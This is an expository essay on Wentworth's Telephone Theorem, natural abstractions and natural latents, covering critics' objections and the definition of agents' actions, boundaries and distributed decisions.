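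An optimizer's influence survives in the layer as a whole but fades from each entry. If it sets the first entry to 0, it permanently changes the odds for how many 0s appear in later layers. But if its target is one particular clerk's entry, it does no better than with a single row, because only one route leads to that clerk and the two extra copies made at each step don't help.

### Chaos

The chaotic collisions in the box of gas destroy any influence that isn't carried by a conserved quantity. Yet chaos can also help a well-informed controller. Both effects appear in a very simple system, which starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at every step and drops the whole part:

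$$x_{t+1} = 2 x_t \bmod 1$$

Suppose each step doubles a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, which becomes 0.2. Any error in $x$ also doubles at each step. An observer who knows $x$ only to the nearest thousandth can say almost nothing about its value ten steps later, because the error has grown by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

Because of the doubling, someone who knows $x$ exactly can put the number anywhere they like after twenty steps by moving it less than a millionth now. But if random disturbances of about a millionth also occur at each step, the doubling amplifies them too, and nobody can predict where the number will end up. A controller therefore has to keep measuring the number and adjusting it.

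In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke published a method for keeping a chaotic system close to a repeating cycle. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many cycles that it could repeat forever if nothing disturbed it, but they are unstable, so the system soon drifts away from any it comes near. The method is to choose one of these cycles, wait until the system passes close to it, and then slightly adjust something that affects the system, so that it moves towards the cycle. A small correction on each pass keeps it there.

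The doubling system has such a cycle between 1/3 and 2/3. An uncorrected disturbance of one ten-thousandth would carry the system well away from the cycle in about ten steps. But if the controller cancels each disturbance as soon as it occurs, it can hold the system there indefinitely with pushes no larger than the disturbances.

This doesn't contradict the Telephone Theorem. The chaotic system soon loses all trace of any one push, but the controller stores its target cycle. A layer that separates the past from the future has to include the controller, and the controller's memory is the constraint that carries the choice of cycle forward.

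Sensitivity to small pushes is not enough for steering. A butterfly flapping its wings may change the weather a month later, but if enough noise enters along the way, the odds of a storm are the same as if it hadn't. Measured in bits, the butterfly has applied almost no optimization to the storm.

Chaos alone also doesn't erase information. In classical physics, the exact positions and velocities of all the molecules in an isolated box determine every earlier and later state. Exact snapshots would therefore lose nothing, and the constraint would be the complete state of the gas. Information is lost only if noise enters, and in Wentworth's account that noise comes from quantum uncertainty. A blurred snapshot can't serve as a layer because it doesn't block every path, since the details it leaves out still affect later moments.

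### Is the theorem close to a tautology?

Leon Lang called the mathematics "pretty tautological", in a summary he described as uncharitable, though he found the proof far from trivial. On his reading, the theorem makes two claims. The first is that predicting $M_0$ from $M_n$ requires only the probabilities that $M_n$ implies for $M_0$, which is true by definition. The second is that these probabilities change less and less along the chain, because the chain can't keep losing information forever.

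Much of this is fair. The $f_n$ in the proof is just a list of probabilities, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will correspond to anything as convenient as temperature or the length of a message. Lang supposed that Wentworth wanted to replace the list with quantities like these, and had no idea how to find them in general. Wentworth thinks the theorem helps, because finding quantities on which two neighbouring layers agree is much easier than computing probabilities over a long distance. But as with the letters A to E, a distinction may survive one step perfectly and still be lost many steps later, so a search for constraints has to cover more than one pair of layers.

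Lang's other objection was that the theorem keeps $M_0$ fixed and varies the layer used to predict it. Wentworth's interpretation instead requires a summary of something nearby that is enough to predict everything far away. Steering also needs a result in this direction, because it depends on which differences between an optimizer's outputs still matter at a distance. If two outputs give the same probabilities for layer $M_n$, they also give the same probabilities for every later layer, so the set of differences that matter can't grow. But the theorem doesn't show that what remains is simple.

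### From the theorem to its interpretation

Lang later wrote *Natural Abstractions* (2023) with Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner. It is a long review of Wentworth's work on abstraction and includes a formal version of the theorem. In this version, for any Markov chain whose variables are discrete or have probability densities, there are functions $f_n$ such that $f_n(M_n)$ contains all the information $M_n$ has about $M_0$ and converges in probability to some limit. In other words, the chance that $f_n(M_n)$ is noticeably different from the limit shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

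Under the formal version, neighbouring layers need not become more and more likely to agree exactly. In the strings example, the averages of two successive rounds have no chance of being exactly equal, however many rounds there are. Wentworth's essay is clear about this, but *Natural Abstractions* quotes a later summary of his in which information lasts only if it is carried by "quantities which are exactly equal between two parts of the system". Taken literally, that condition would rule out the strings, the tree of clerks and the row of increasingly careful clerks.

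Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theorem is about an infinite distance, whereas most useful abstractions apply at finite ones. The speed at which a gear rotates matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has washed it out at the distance of another galaxy, and it will certainly be gone by the heat death of the universe. Soares objected more sharply that the theorem covers only the infinite case, and that its claim about that case isn't the limit of sensible claims about finite cases.

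The clerks who confuse red and blue ink once in a million copies show why this matters:

| Clerks passed | Chance that the colour is still right | Information about the colour (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99999 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0.909 | 0.561 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.568 | 0.013 |

The theorem implies that neither the colour nor the bit that the same clerks miscopy one time in ten survives in the infinite limit. But the bit is useless after ten or twenty clerks, while the colour is reliable for thousands, so an optimizer whose target is a hundred layers away could use the colour but not the bit.

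Soares's complaint isn't entirely right, because the proof can give a finite statement. If a step loses $\varepsilon$ bits, the average disagreement between Ann's probabilities and Ben's is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon \ln 2}{2}}$$

where the disagreement is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. If a step loses a thousandth of a bit, their probabilities differ by less than two percentage points on average. Since a source of 3 bits allows at most 3,000 steps that lose this much or more, all the others must meet this standard.

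But this result is weak, because it doesn't show where on the route the bad steps are, and good steps don't guarantee that anything survives. Each of the clerks with the coloured ink loses at most about 0.00002 bits, but a million of them together lose nearly all the information. Wentworth agreed with the criticism. He found that just adding error terms to his arguments gave rather weak results, and he admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend them to finite distances. He defended his informal proofs by saying he hadn't wanted to formalize them before he knew how to handle approximations.

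### How many constraints there are

The theorem also sets no limit on how much information survives. Wentworth had written that the information relevant at a distance fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system, and that this claim was "now basically proven". Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that our universe has good summaries of this kind, but replied that the theorem does not establish the number of dimensions. It also holds for a chain that preserves everything, where the summary is as large as the original.

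Wentworth conceded the point. He wrote that he had been a bit overexcited and had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that there were always few deterministic constraints. In hindsight, he thought this was arguably not true in general.

Three numbers are enough to describe what lasts in the box of gas, so an agent who wants to influence the gas tomorrow has only a few things to adjust. A digital film, however, can pass through a hundred servers, each of which corrects errors before sending it on, and arrive with all of its billions of bits intact. Each bit is a deterministic constraint that the sender can set separately.

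## Abstractions as the information that survives

The Telephone Theorem is part of Wentworth's theory of abstraction. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of a system's details and still supports good predictions. For example, one could describe a computer electron by electron, but engineers track only the voltages at certain points on its chips, and programmers ignore the voltages and treat the chips as logical circuits. Each of these simpler descriptions contains far less information than the one before it but predicts what the machine will do almost as well.

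Wentworth proposes that the details worth keeping are the ones that still make a difference far away. In an example from *Natural Abstractions*, a mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading. It doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because noise soon wipes out any effect the hairs might have on the mouse. A dog chasing the cat would also need to know the cat's position and heading, and so would a person calling the cat in for dinner.

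Distance filters information in the same way for everyone, so Wentworth expects many different minds to settle on the same abstractions. This is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Minds can still differ in what they track. One may track how fast a gear is turning and another its temperature, but neither tracks the jiggling of one atom inside it. Wentworth also expects the set of natural abstractions to be roughly discrete. If minds could just as well track any weighted sum of speed and temperature, two minds with similar summaries might never share a concept.

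The evidence for shared abstractions is mixed. Children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings before they hear it. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle, although only some animals arrange them in the pinwheel pattern found in the visual cortex. Artificial neural networks also often develop similar internal features. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different ways of representing a mathematical task.

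### From distance to redundancy

Defining abstraction by distance requires choosing a source and a direction, as in the example of the house with two antennas. Wentworth later removed that choice by defining abstraction through information that many parts of a system share. To find it, we can erase one variable's value and draw a new one from its probabilities given all the others, then repeat this with other variables for a long time. Whatever never changes is *redundant information*, because the rest of the system could always restore it.

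Suppose the clerks of two neighbouring ledgers never confuse red ink with blue but miscopy the bit one time in ten. If someone alternately erases each entry and redraws it from the other, the colour never changes, while the correlation with the original bit shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each redraw. The redraws form a Markov chain, so the Telephone Theorem applies, with the number of redraws as the distance. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and usually want its samples to become independent of the starting point quickly, whereas Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting point that persists.

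The definition can count too much as redundant. If a mechanism keeps the number of switches that are on even among three switches, any two determine the third. Redrawing one switch given the other two then never changes anything, so all the information in the switches counts as redundant, even though one switch alone gives no information about either of the others. Natural latents avoid this by requiring that each part alone be enough to recover the shared information.

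### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* introduces the idea with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are all that the two pictures have in common, and either picture shows all of them.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into two conditions. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observed parts of the world and $\Lambda$ a latent. *Mediation* means that the parts are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

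$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

*Redundancy* means that each part alone determines $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Real cases satisfy them only approximately, so each condition has an error, measured in bits. For two parts, the mediation error is the mutual information that remains between them given $\Lambda$, and the redundancy error is the larger of the two entropies above. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks, because either chunk is enough to estimate it closely and the molecules in the two chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

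A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objected that no single atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, since an atom in the same state could be part of a cat or an elephant. Redundancy therefore fails for single atoms and holds only for much larger pieces or special ones such as DNA. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a biased die has the same problem, because one roll gives very little information about the bias. They solve this by grouping 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500, each of which gives a good estimate. Grouping works for the die and probably for most of the dog, but the theory takes the choice of pieces as given.

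### A mediator determines what is redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem concerns two latents that may come from different models. If $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

To see why, suppose we know $\Lambda$ but $\Lambda'$ could still take more than one value. Looking at $X_1$ would reveal $\Lambda'$, and since $X_2$ also determines $\Lambda'$, this would rule out some values of $X_2$. But by mediation, $X_1$ gives no information about $X_2$ once we know $\Lambda$. So $\Lambda$ must determine $\Lambda'$.

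With errors, the uncertainty that remains is at most the sum of three terms:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

This is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

Their worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which here is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The first median satisfies redundancy only approximately. The first batch determines it, but someone who sees only the second batch remains uncertain about it by 0.058 bits on average. Most of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, for which the median could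 plausibly be either heads or tails.

By the theorem, the bias then determines the median to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. The three-term formula gives 0.058 because only one of its terms is nonzero. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is about three times too high here but still useful.

The median isn't a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, which can't be predicted from "mostly heads" alone. The bias mediates perfectly, but it is a real number, so no finite batch determines it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but leaves the batches slightly dependent, so one has to balance the two errors.

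### Translating between two models

The theorem implies that any mediator determines a natural latent and a natural latent determines every redundant variable. Two natural latents for the same parts therefore determine each other, which means they carry the same information under different labels.

Wentworth and Lorell use this to ask when one agent's concepts translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation, but their models may otherwise be completely different. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

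If Alice's latent is natural, then by the central theorem Bob's latent determines it. For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since conditioning on $X_1$ trivially makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent. Alice's latent then has to be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also have used $X_2$, so her latent has to be a function of $X_2$ too. Together these give redundancy.

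A scientist could use the result to protect a concept against future changes in theory. If the old theory's predictions about two parts of the world were right, and a new theory fully explains how those parts are related, the new theory must contain the old one's natural latents in some form. The translation may still be hard to find, and a given pair of parts may have no natural latent. Minds also may not use the natural latents that do exist. Wentworth and Lorell offer only intuitive reasons to expect that they will, such as that a predictor with little memory would do well to store the smallest mediator.

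An exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint. The two neighbouring ledgers with coloured ink therefore have no exact natural latent. The colour is the only thing that each ledger determines by itself, but given the colour, their bits still match nine times out of ten, which leaves a mediation error of 0.531 bits. Between ledgers twenty copies apart, that error is only 0.0001 bits, so the colour is a very good approximate natural latent.

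If the clerks confuse the inks once in a million copies, the colour's redundancy error also grows with distance, since it equals the information about the colour that copying has lost. The colour works well as a natural latent only for ledgers between about ten and a few thousand copies apart. The two errors show how well it works at each distance, whereas the Telephone Theorem describes the limit of infinite distance.

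### From distant goals to conserved quantities

One of Wentworth and Lorell's intuitive examples links the theory of abstraction to steering. In some Markov chains, such as the row of clerks with coloured ink, after some number of steps $T$ the state splits into a part that has almost certainly stayed the same and a part that the chain has thoroughly scrambled. The conserved part is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the state $T$ steps later.

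Let $M_0$ be the state in which an optimizer leaves the world, $M_T$ the state $T$ steps later, and $C = f(M_0)$ the conserved part. Suppose the target $X$ is a feature of $M_T$ or of something later. If the split is exact, the argument runs as follows:

1. The optimizer can affect $X$ only through $M_T$.
2. Given $C$, the rest of $M_0$ makes no difference to $M_T$. This is mediation.
3. Two actions that give $C$ the same value therefore give $X$ the same probabilities.
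4. So an agent that cares only about $X$ can rank its actions by their effect on $C$ alone.

In symbols, a utility $u$ over the target becomes a utility $v$ over the conserved part:

$$E[u(X) \mid do(M_0 = m)] = v(f(m)), \qquad v(c) = E[u(X) \mid C = c]$$

This is the carrying back of utilities by dynamic programming, except that it stops at $C$ instead of going all the way to the actions. The operator's lamp is a small case, with the parity of the switches as $C$. Redundancy adds that influence over $C$ isn't lost along the way. Since $M_T$ depends on the past only through $C$ and also reveals $C$, exactly as many bits of optimization reach $M_T$ as the optimizer applied to $C$:

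$$D(P(M_T) \,\|\, Q(M_T)) = D(P(C) \,\|\, Q(C))$$

Suppose an optimizer wants the entry twenty copies down the row to be a red 0, which has utility 1, while any other entry has utility 0. If the clerks never confuse the inks, writing the first entry in red rather than blue raises the expected utility by about 0.5. With red ink, writing a 0 rather than a 1 raises it by only about 0.01, so almost all the expected utility the optimizer can gain comes from its choice of ink. Compared with a random colour and a random bit, the optimizer applies 2 bits of optimization to the first entry, and 1.0001 bits reach the distant one.

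A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly thought that a shared environment has a few "levers" that control its long-term conditions, so agents with long-term goals all want to control the same ones. The information-channel argument supports the claim that there are few levers if $C$ is small. But two agents may want to push a lever in opposite directions, and if $C$ is as large as a digital film, they may care about completely different parts of it.

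### Where the argument weakens

The conserved part, $C$, can't be strictly conserved, because the optimizer has to be able to change it. For example, nobody inside an isolated world can change its total energy, but someone can heat a box of gas with energy from elsewhere, and the box then keeps that energy. So $C$ has to be something that the optimizer can change but the rest of the world doesn't.

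Approximation causes a more serious problem. The mediation error is an average over the reference distribution, and an optimizer may choose states that almost never occur in it. Suppose each ledger entry also contains a 1,020-bit text, which the clerks normally replace with random characters but copy exactly if it begins with a particular 20-bit sequence. About one random text in a million begins this way, so leaving the text out of $C$ causes an error of only about a thousandth of a bit. An optimizer who knows the opening sequence can still send a 1,000-bit message to any distance, even though the colour is an excellent natural latent by this average measure.

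Adding the specially marked texts to $C$ repairs the argument, but only someone who knows about the opening sequence would think to add them. A small average error therefore limits what a typical or random action can do. Limiting a well-informed optimizer requires $C$ to account for everything even in the unusual states the optimizer can produce.

Finer knowledge has a similar effect. The chunks of gas are independent given the temperature only for someone who can't track individual molecules. If a controller knows the noiseless doubling system exactly, nothing is scrambled for it, so $C$ is the entire state and the argument rules out nothing.

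The argument also applies to each decision separately, using the distance that remains when it is made, so a host who attends the party can still settle the scrambled details that evening.

Some goals can't be optimized for even if the split is exact. If $C$ carries no information about $X$, then $v$ is constant and all actions are equally good. This is the case for someone who wants to control a single molecule in the box of gas tomorrow.

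### Does the world choose the abstractions, or the observer?

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are alike. If one of two otherwise identical systems has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will develop the concept of blue. Memory also matters, and he shows with a simple game that goals do too.

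A player moves a cursor around a 6-by-6 board of black and white pixels and can flip the pixel under it. One player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, this player could follow a table that lists what to do at each pixel and would never need the idea of a half. With only enough memory for a short program, the player would probably come up with "top half" and "bottom half". A second player, with just as little memory, earns points for a white outer rim and a black inner square, and would sort the same pixels into "rim" and "middle". For any abstraction one names, Harwood offers to construct a system that lacks it.

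Wentworth accepted that two minds must live in mostly the same environment and rejected the other conditions. Humans can't see radio waves or infrared light, but both became useful concepts to them as their abilities grew. Another commenter mentioned people who are both deaf and blind, some of whom learn to follow speech by touching the speaker's face. According to Wentworth, minds with different goals should still converge if those goals reward fairly general abilities and the minds acquire them. If they didn't converge, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Weaker minds would use smaller selections from the same discrete set.

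He also expected this because a mind that reasons without abstractions needs an enormous amount of computation to be correct, for example to simulate the world down to the quantum level. A mind that uses a bad abstraction can be wrong. To reason correctly with little computation, it has to use the natural ones. Wentworth has argued elsewhere that some goals lead a mind to develop general abilities because it learns only late what it is aiming for. For example, someone playing a game with an unknown winning condition does well to collect resources and information that would help with many possible conditions.

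The pixel game lacks these features, since each player knows the scoring and needs no other skill. Every pixel also keeps its colour until a player flips it, so $C$ is the whole board, and each player's utility function determines which groups of pixels matter. A commenter pointed out that if both players shared a board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict what would happen next. That is a good reply for worlds with several agents, but it makes the rim a natural abstraction only because somebody already cares about it. The game does show that conservation alone doesn't determine which summaries minds will use.

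Harwood suggested that defenders of the hypothesis could try to prove that nobody can pursue a goal better than chance unless the goal is expressed in natural abstractions. For distant goals, the argument from the conserved part comes close to proving this, because an agent can do nothing useful toward a goal about things that $C$ doesn't affect. But the argument doesn't show that a successful agent must have a concept of $C$, since an agent with enough memory, like the pixel player with unlimited memory, could follow a table of actions that happens to set $C$ correctly.

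Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, accepts the mathematics of natural latents but argues that the definition doesn't imply that the important variables in reality will usually satisfy it, or that every capable mind will find them. She thinks a simpler explanation for the similarities between current AI systems is that people took the photographs and wrote the texts these systems train on. Systems trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics or protein folding might form concepts that don't match ours at all.

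A commenter on her essay reported experiments that fit neither side well. A model that had memorized its training texts, with 97% accuracy on them, learned nothing it could apply to new ones. The same kind of model, trained on too many texts to memorize, reached only 43% accuracy but formed concepts that carried over to novels it had never seen, as one would expect from Harwood's case of limited memory. The commenter also found that the same training signal was useful for both text and data on gene activity, which shared human writing doesn't easily explain. These unpublished results from one person are weak evidence.

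Stakenborg also challenges Wentworth's favourite example, the gas. To define a gas's entropy, physicists divide its possible states into cells, and the laws governing the molecules don't fix the size of those cells. Temperature has no single basis in microscopic physics either, because a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can both have a temperature. The second point does little to weaken the case for natural latents. Under the redundancy condition, each part can determine the latent by a different formula, so molecules and photons in the same hot box can both reveal its temperature.

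The entropy of the gas depends on the choice of cells, but its energy doesn't. An observer's precision does affect what counts as scrambled. Someone with much finer instruments could use other features of the gas for a while, such as a sound wave crossing the box, but would still need its energy to predict the gas an hour later.

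## Actions, observations and the boundary of an agent

Wentworth uses the contrast between a gas's energy, which lasts, and the arrangement of its molecules, which gets scrambled, to decide what counts as an agent's actions and observations. His 2022 essay at first counts every arrow that crosses the cut between agent and environment as an action or an observation. Under that definition, every impact of an air molecule on a person's skin would be an observation and every rebound an action, and each square metre of skin receives more than $10^{27}$ impacts a second.

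An agent's boundary can also move. For example, a driver can identify with the car, and someone who loses a limb stops identifying with the limb. Wentworth has heard that potty training can distress small children because they have to throw away something that came from their own body.

### Actions as summaries

His answer relies on the Telephone Theorem. Since an agent affects distant things only through the information that the layers in between conserve, he counts only this outgoing summary as its actions. Its observations are the summary that flows in from distant things. Single collisions don't count because noise soon erases the information about them, although their combined effect survives as temperature and pressure. On Leon Lang's reading, actions are therefore a matter of degree, and something is more action-like when more of its information lasts and travels further.

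The new definition also explains why the boundary can move. Suppose a driver turns the steering wheel by 30 degrees, which turns the front wheels by 2 degrees and takes the car onto a side road. The action is the turn of the hands if the cut is at the driver's skin, and the turn of the wheels if it is at the tyres. Anyone who knows the steering ratio can compute one from the other, so both cuts give the same summary. The cuts differ in local details, such as the pressure of each finger at the skin or the flexing of the rubber at the tyres, but these don't affect which town the car reaches. Wentworth suggests that one could stop tying the boundary to a particular cut.

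In the example of the clerks with coloured ink, suppose an agent writes the first entry, and someone redraws the boundary so that the agent includes the first three clerks. The colour at the new boundary is always the one the agent wrote, but the bit is different 24% of the time. Only the colour still matters at the twentieth ledger, and it is the same at both boundaries.

This works only if nothing between the two cuts adds lasting information of its own. If a passenger grabs the steering wheel, the passenger may end up choosing the route. The cut at the skin leaves the passenger in the environment, while the cut at the tyres makes the passenger part of the agent. The target also has to be far from both cuts. A pedestrian beside the car may respond to the driver's wave, but the wave makes no difference in the next town. Wentworth conceded in a comment on *Distributed Decisions* that he hadn't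 specified how far, or over what kind of distance, a summary has to last.

### Viruses, mutations and the wired rock

The commenter Pattern pointed out that tiny interactions sometimes have large consequences, as with viruses and cancer. Wentworth agreed that physical size is an imperfect guide to whether an interaction matters. The definition handles these cases well because it depends on what survives, regardless of size. Nothing copies the push of an air molecule, but a virus that gets into a cell makes copies of itself, and a cell copies a mutation each time it divides. After 30 rounds of division, about a billion cells can carry the mutation.

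But the definition now counts too much. If someone unknowingly passes on a virus, the virus's genes are information that flows out and lasts, so infecting people counts as one of that person's actions. Similarly, a mutation caused by radiation from a distant source counts as an observation, although the person perceives nothing. Wentworth mentions a milder case in *Distributed Decisions*. The concrete in a shop's walls carries information about the concrete in a factory's walls, but no decision controls it, so he leaves it out when he looks for resources. An infection is harder to leave out, because the person could have stayed at home. The outgoing summary contains everything an agent could be doing at a distance, but picking out what it is trying to do also requires knowing its target.

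The rock that aysja described, whose internal state determines which buttons a person presses, is a more serious problem for the summary definition. Suppose the rock has two possible states, and the person presses one button for each, turning a distant lamp on or off. One bit then passes intact from the rock through the person to the lamp, so the rock acts under the definition. Drawing the boundary around the rock alone gives the same summary as drawing it around the rock and the person, for the same reason that the driver's skin and the car's tyres do. The freedom to move the boundary, which seemed right for the car, therefore fails to distinguish an optimizer from something it merely consults.

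Robustness, which Wentworth said his essay leaves out, would distinguish the rock from the person. We can test for it here too by rewiring the lamp. The rock stays in the same state, whereas a person who cares about the lamp and hears about the change will swap the buttons. If the person keeps following the old rule, neither of them is steering the lamp, and the optimizer, if there is one, is whoever made the rule. We can't tell which case holds from the summary alone, because it describes what passes through the channel and not how the rock or the person would respond to a different channel.

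### Whose concepts?

Adam Shimi liked the new definition of actions but was less sure about observations. If an agent observes the summary, the definition seems to assume that the agent already has the right concepts for describing the world.

The bacterium *E. coli* suggests that an agent can use an observation without having a concept of what it measures. As Wentworth explained on AXRP, a molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when it senses sugar and loses them at a steady rate. If the sugar concentration stays constant, the number of phosphate groups drifts back to a baseline, so it indicates whether the concentration is rising or falling. Readings at this scale are very noisy, and the arrival of one sugar molecule reveals almost nothing about where the sugar is coming from. The trend reveals much more, and the cell's chemistry extracts it without any concept of concentration,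 which only the person modelling the cell needs.

Shimi suggested that an agent observes some of the summary but not necessarily all of it. A colour-blind driver, for example, may use the position of a traffic light to tell whether to stop, without using the colour that also reaches the eye. This seems the better definition, but applying it requires finding out which part of the summary changes the agent's behaviour, and the summary doesn't contain that information.

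Wentworth also admitted that he had not established a causal direction in his essays that would separate actions from observations. He expected this to be difficult when both sides jointly determine part of the summary. If a buyer and a seller haggle, for instance, the agreed price affects the accounts of both for years. The price is partly the seller's action and partly something the seller learns about the buyer.

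### Boundaries drawn by Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues start from an agent's boundary instead of its distant effects. According to *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018), anything that exists as a separate thing has a Markov blanket between its internal and external states. The blanket consists of sensory states, which internal states don't influence, and active states, which external states don't influence. A cell whose blanket breaks down stops being a cell. On this view, living things persist by minimizing *free energy*, an upper limit on how surprising their sensory states are. They do this both by updating their internal states and by acting on the world.

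In the theory of abstraction, a blanket is a mediator because the inside and the outside are independent given the blanket. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then implies that the blanket determines anything that one could compute both from the inside alone and from distant things alone. So if the summary is redundant in this sense, the blanket contains it, along with everything else that crosses the boundary, including what does not matter far away.

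However, a blanket doesn't settle where the agent ends. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy saw a conflict between the need for a blanket and theories on which the mind extends into the body and its surroundings. Clark replied in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the Markov property "picks out neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". Kirchhoff and colleagues likewise describe blankets nested within blankets, from the parts of a cell out to parts of the local environment, so a driver and a car could share a blanket.

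Markov blankets are also too common to identify agents on their own. Two pendulums that hang from the same movable beam have one, the beam itself, and Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that the pendulums minimize free energy in a minimal way. They call a system autonomous only if it can model the consequences of its own future actions and choose between them. A rock has a clear boundary too, as *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out, and it usually lasts longer than that of a living thing. A commenter there replied that a hammer destroys the rock's blanket, while a person hit with a hammer is injured but goes on existing, because people act to keep themselves within certain limits, which is again a form of robustness.

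Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that every snapshot of every microscopic element has a blanket. They therefore apply Occam's razor and look for the division into objects that makes the behaviour of the whole system as simple as possible. Their algorithm labels each element as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment, and the labels can change over time. In simulations it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, where the boundary moves but the material stays in place. The method offers an answer to the question of which boundary is natural, which Wentworth leaves open, but it doesn't distinguish agents from other objects such as flames.

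Beck and Ramstead also classify objects by their blankets. Two objects are of the same type if the histories of their boundaries have the same statistics, which implies that they respond to inputs in the same way. If the boundary is at the skin, two drivers who take identical routes but grip the wheel differently would count as different types, even though they have the same effect on the next town. A driver and a recording that happens to turn the wheel at the right moments could also have the same distant effect, but their blanket statistics would differ if the road ever varied.

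Movement also makes it hard to define an agent's boundary as a Markov blanket. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski gives an argument by Sam Eisenstat about a causal graph whose variables describe places at particular times. If an agent may turn left or right depending on what it sees, no fixed set of these variables surrounds all of the agent and nothing else. Knowing which way it went doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability model. Wentworth replied that a blanket could be any random variable that makes two parts of the world independent once it is known, but added that the simplest setup still lacks something that specifies where the agent is. Demski took such variables to include the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is. He still worried that a blanket that isn't built out of a causal graph may lose the distinction between inputs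 and outputs.

Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, keeps that distinction by dividing the world at each time $t$ into an inside $V_t$, an active boundary $A_t$, a passive boundary $P_t$ and an environment $E_t$. He also allows leaks. The leak inwards, for example, is the information about the environment that gets inside or into the active boundary without passing through the passive one:

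$$I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t)$$

On this account, a blanket with small leaks is still a good boundary. But the formula counts bits only as they cross. Radiation that passes through the skin and changes one letter of DNA adds almost nothing to the count, even if a billion cells carry the change years later. As with collisions, the size of a leak is a poor guide to its distant effects, and the summary is a better one.

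### Many decisions, one target

A Markov blanket can enclose a body as it moves, but some agents are easier to recognise by their decisions. Suppose someone saves money once a year for thirty years to buy a house. A layer that separates all thirty payments from the purchase has to come after the last payment, when the purchase is already near, and only the early payments are far from the purchase. The purchase depends roughly on the total saved, which doesn't show in which years the saver was ill or changed jobs.

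*Distributed Decisions* is about agents of this kind, whose actions may be far from each other as well as from their target. Wentworth had compared an agent to a phased array, and his earlier essay was about the distance to the target. As a rough approximation, a person's brain bases all its decisions on one central state, which it updates every tenth of a second. In a company, a cashier and an editor of advertisements act on different information, and most of what each knows never reaches the other.

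Wentworth gives the example of trying to find the film *10 Things I Hate About You* to watch one evening. If he searches alone and checks Netflix twice because he forgot the first result, something has gone wrong. If a friend is also searching and messages between them are slow, both may check Netflix, and that needn't be a mistake. The two friends don't share one state of knowledge, but they still steer the evening into a small set of outcomes, and Wentworth calls them a distributed Bayesian agent.

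The mathematics is in *Request for Distillation*. Let $w$ be a possible world and $s_i = f_i(w)$ the information available to decision $i$, and let $a_i$ be the rule that turns this information into an action. Together the rules should maximize

$$\sum_w P(w)\, u\big(w, a_1(f_1(w)), \dots, a_n(f_n(w))\big)$$

Someone who learns that the film isn't on Netflix can't affect the worlds in which it is, so the terms for those worlds drop out of the choice. Dividing what remains by the probability of $s_i$ doesn't change which action is best. Each decision therefore maximizes

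$$E[u \mid f_i(w) = s_i]$$

given how the other decisions will be made. Nobody has to pool the information. The argument does assume that an action has no effect in worlds where the decision-maker would have received different information.

A commenter suspected that the friends were failing to coordinate. Suppose the film is on Netflix with probability 0.6 and in a pile of DVDs with probability 0.5, independently, and each friend has time for one search. If both check Netflix, they find it 60% of the time, and if they split up, 80%. Duplication is a mistake here, and the formula gives the same result, because a friend who expects the other to check Netflix does better to search the DVDs. With time for several searches, duplication does much less harm.

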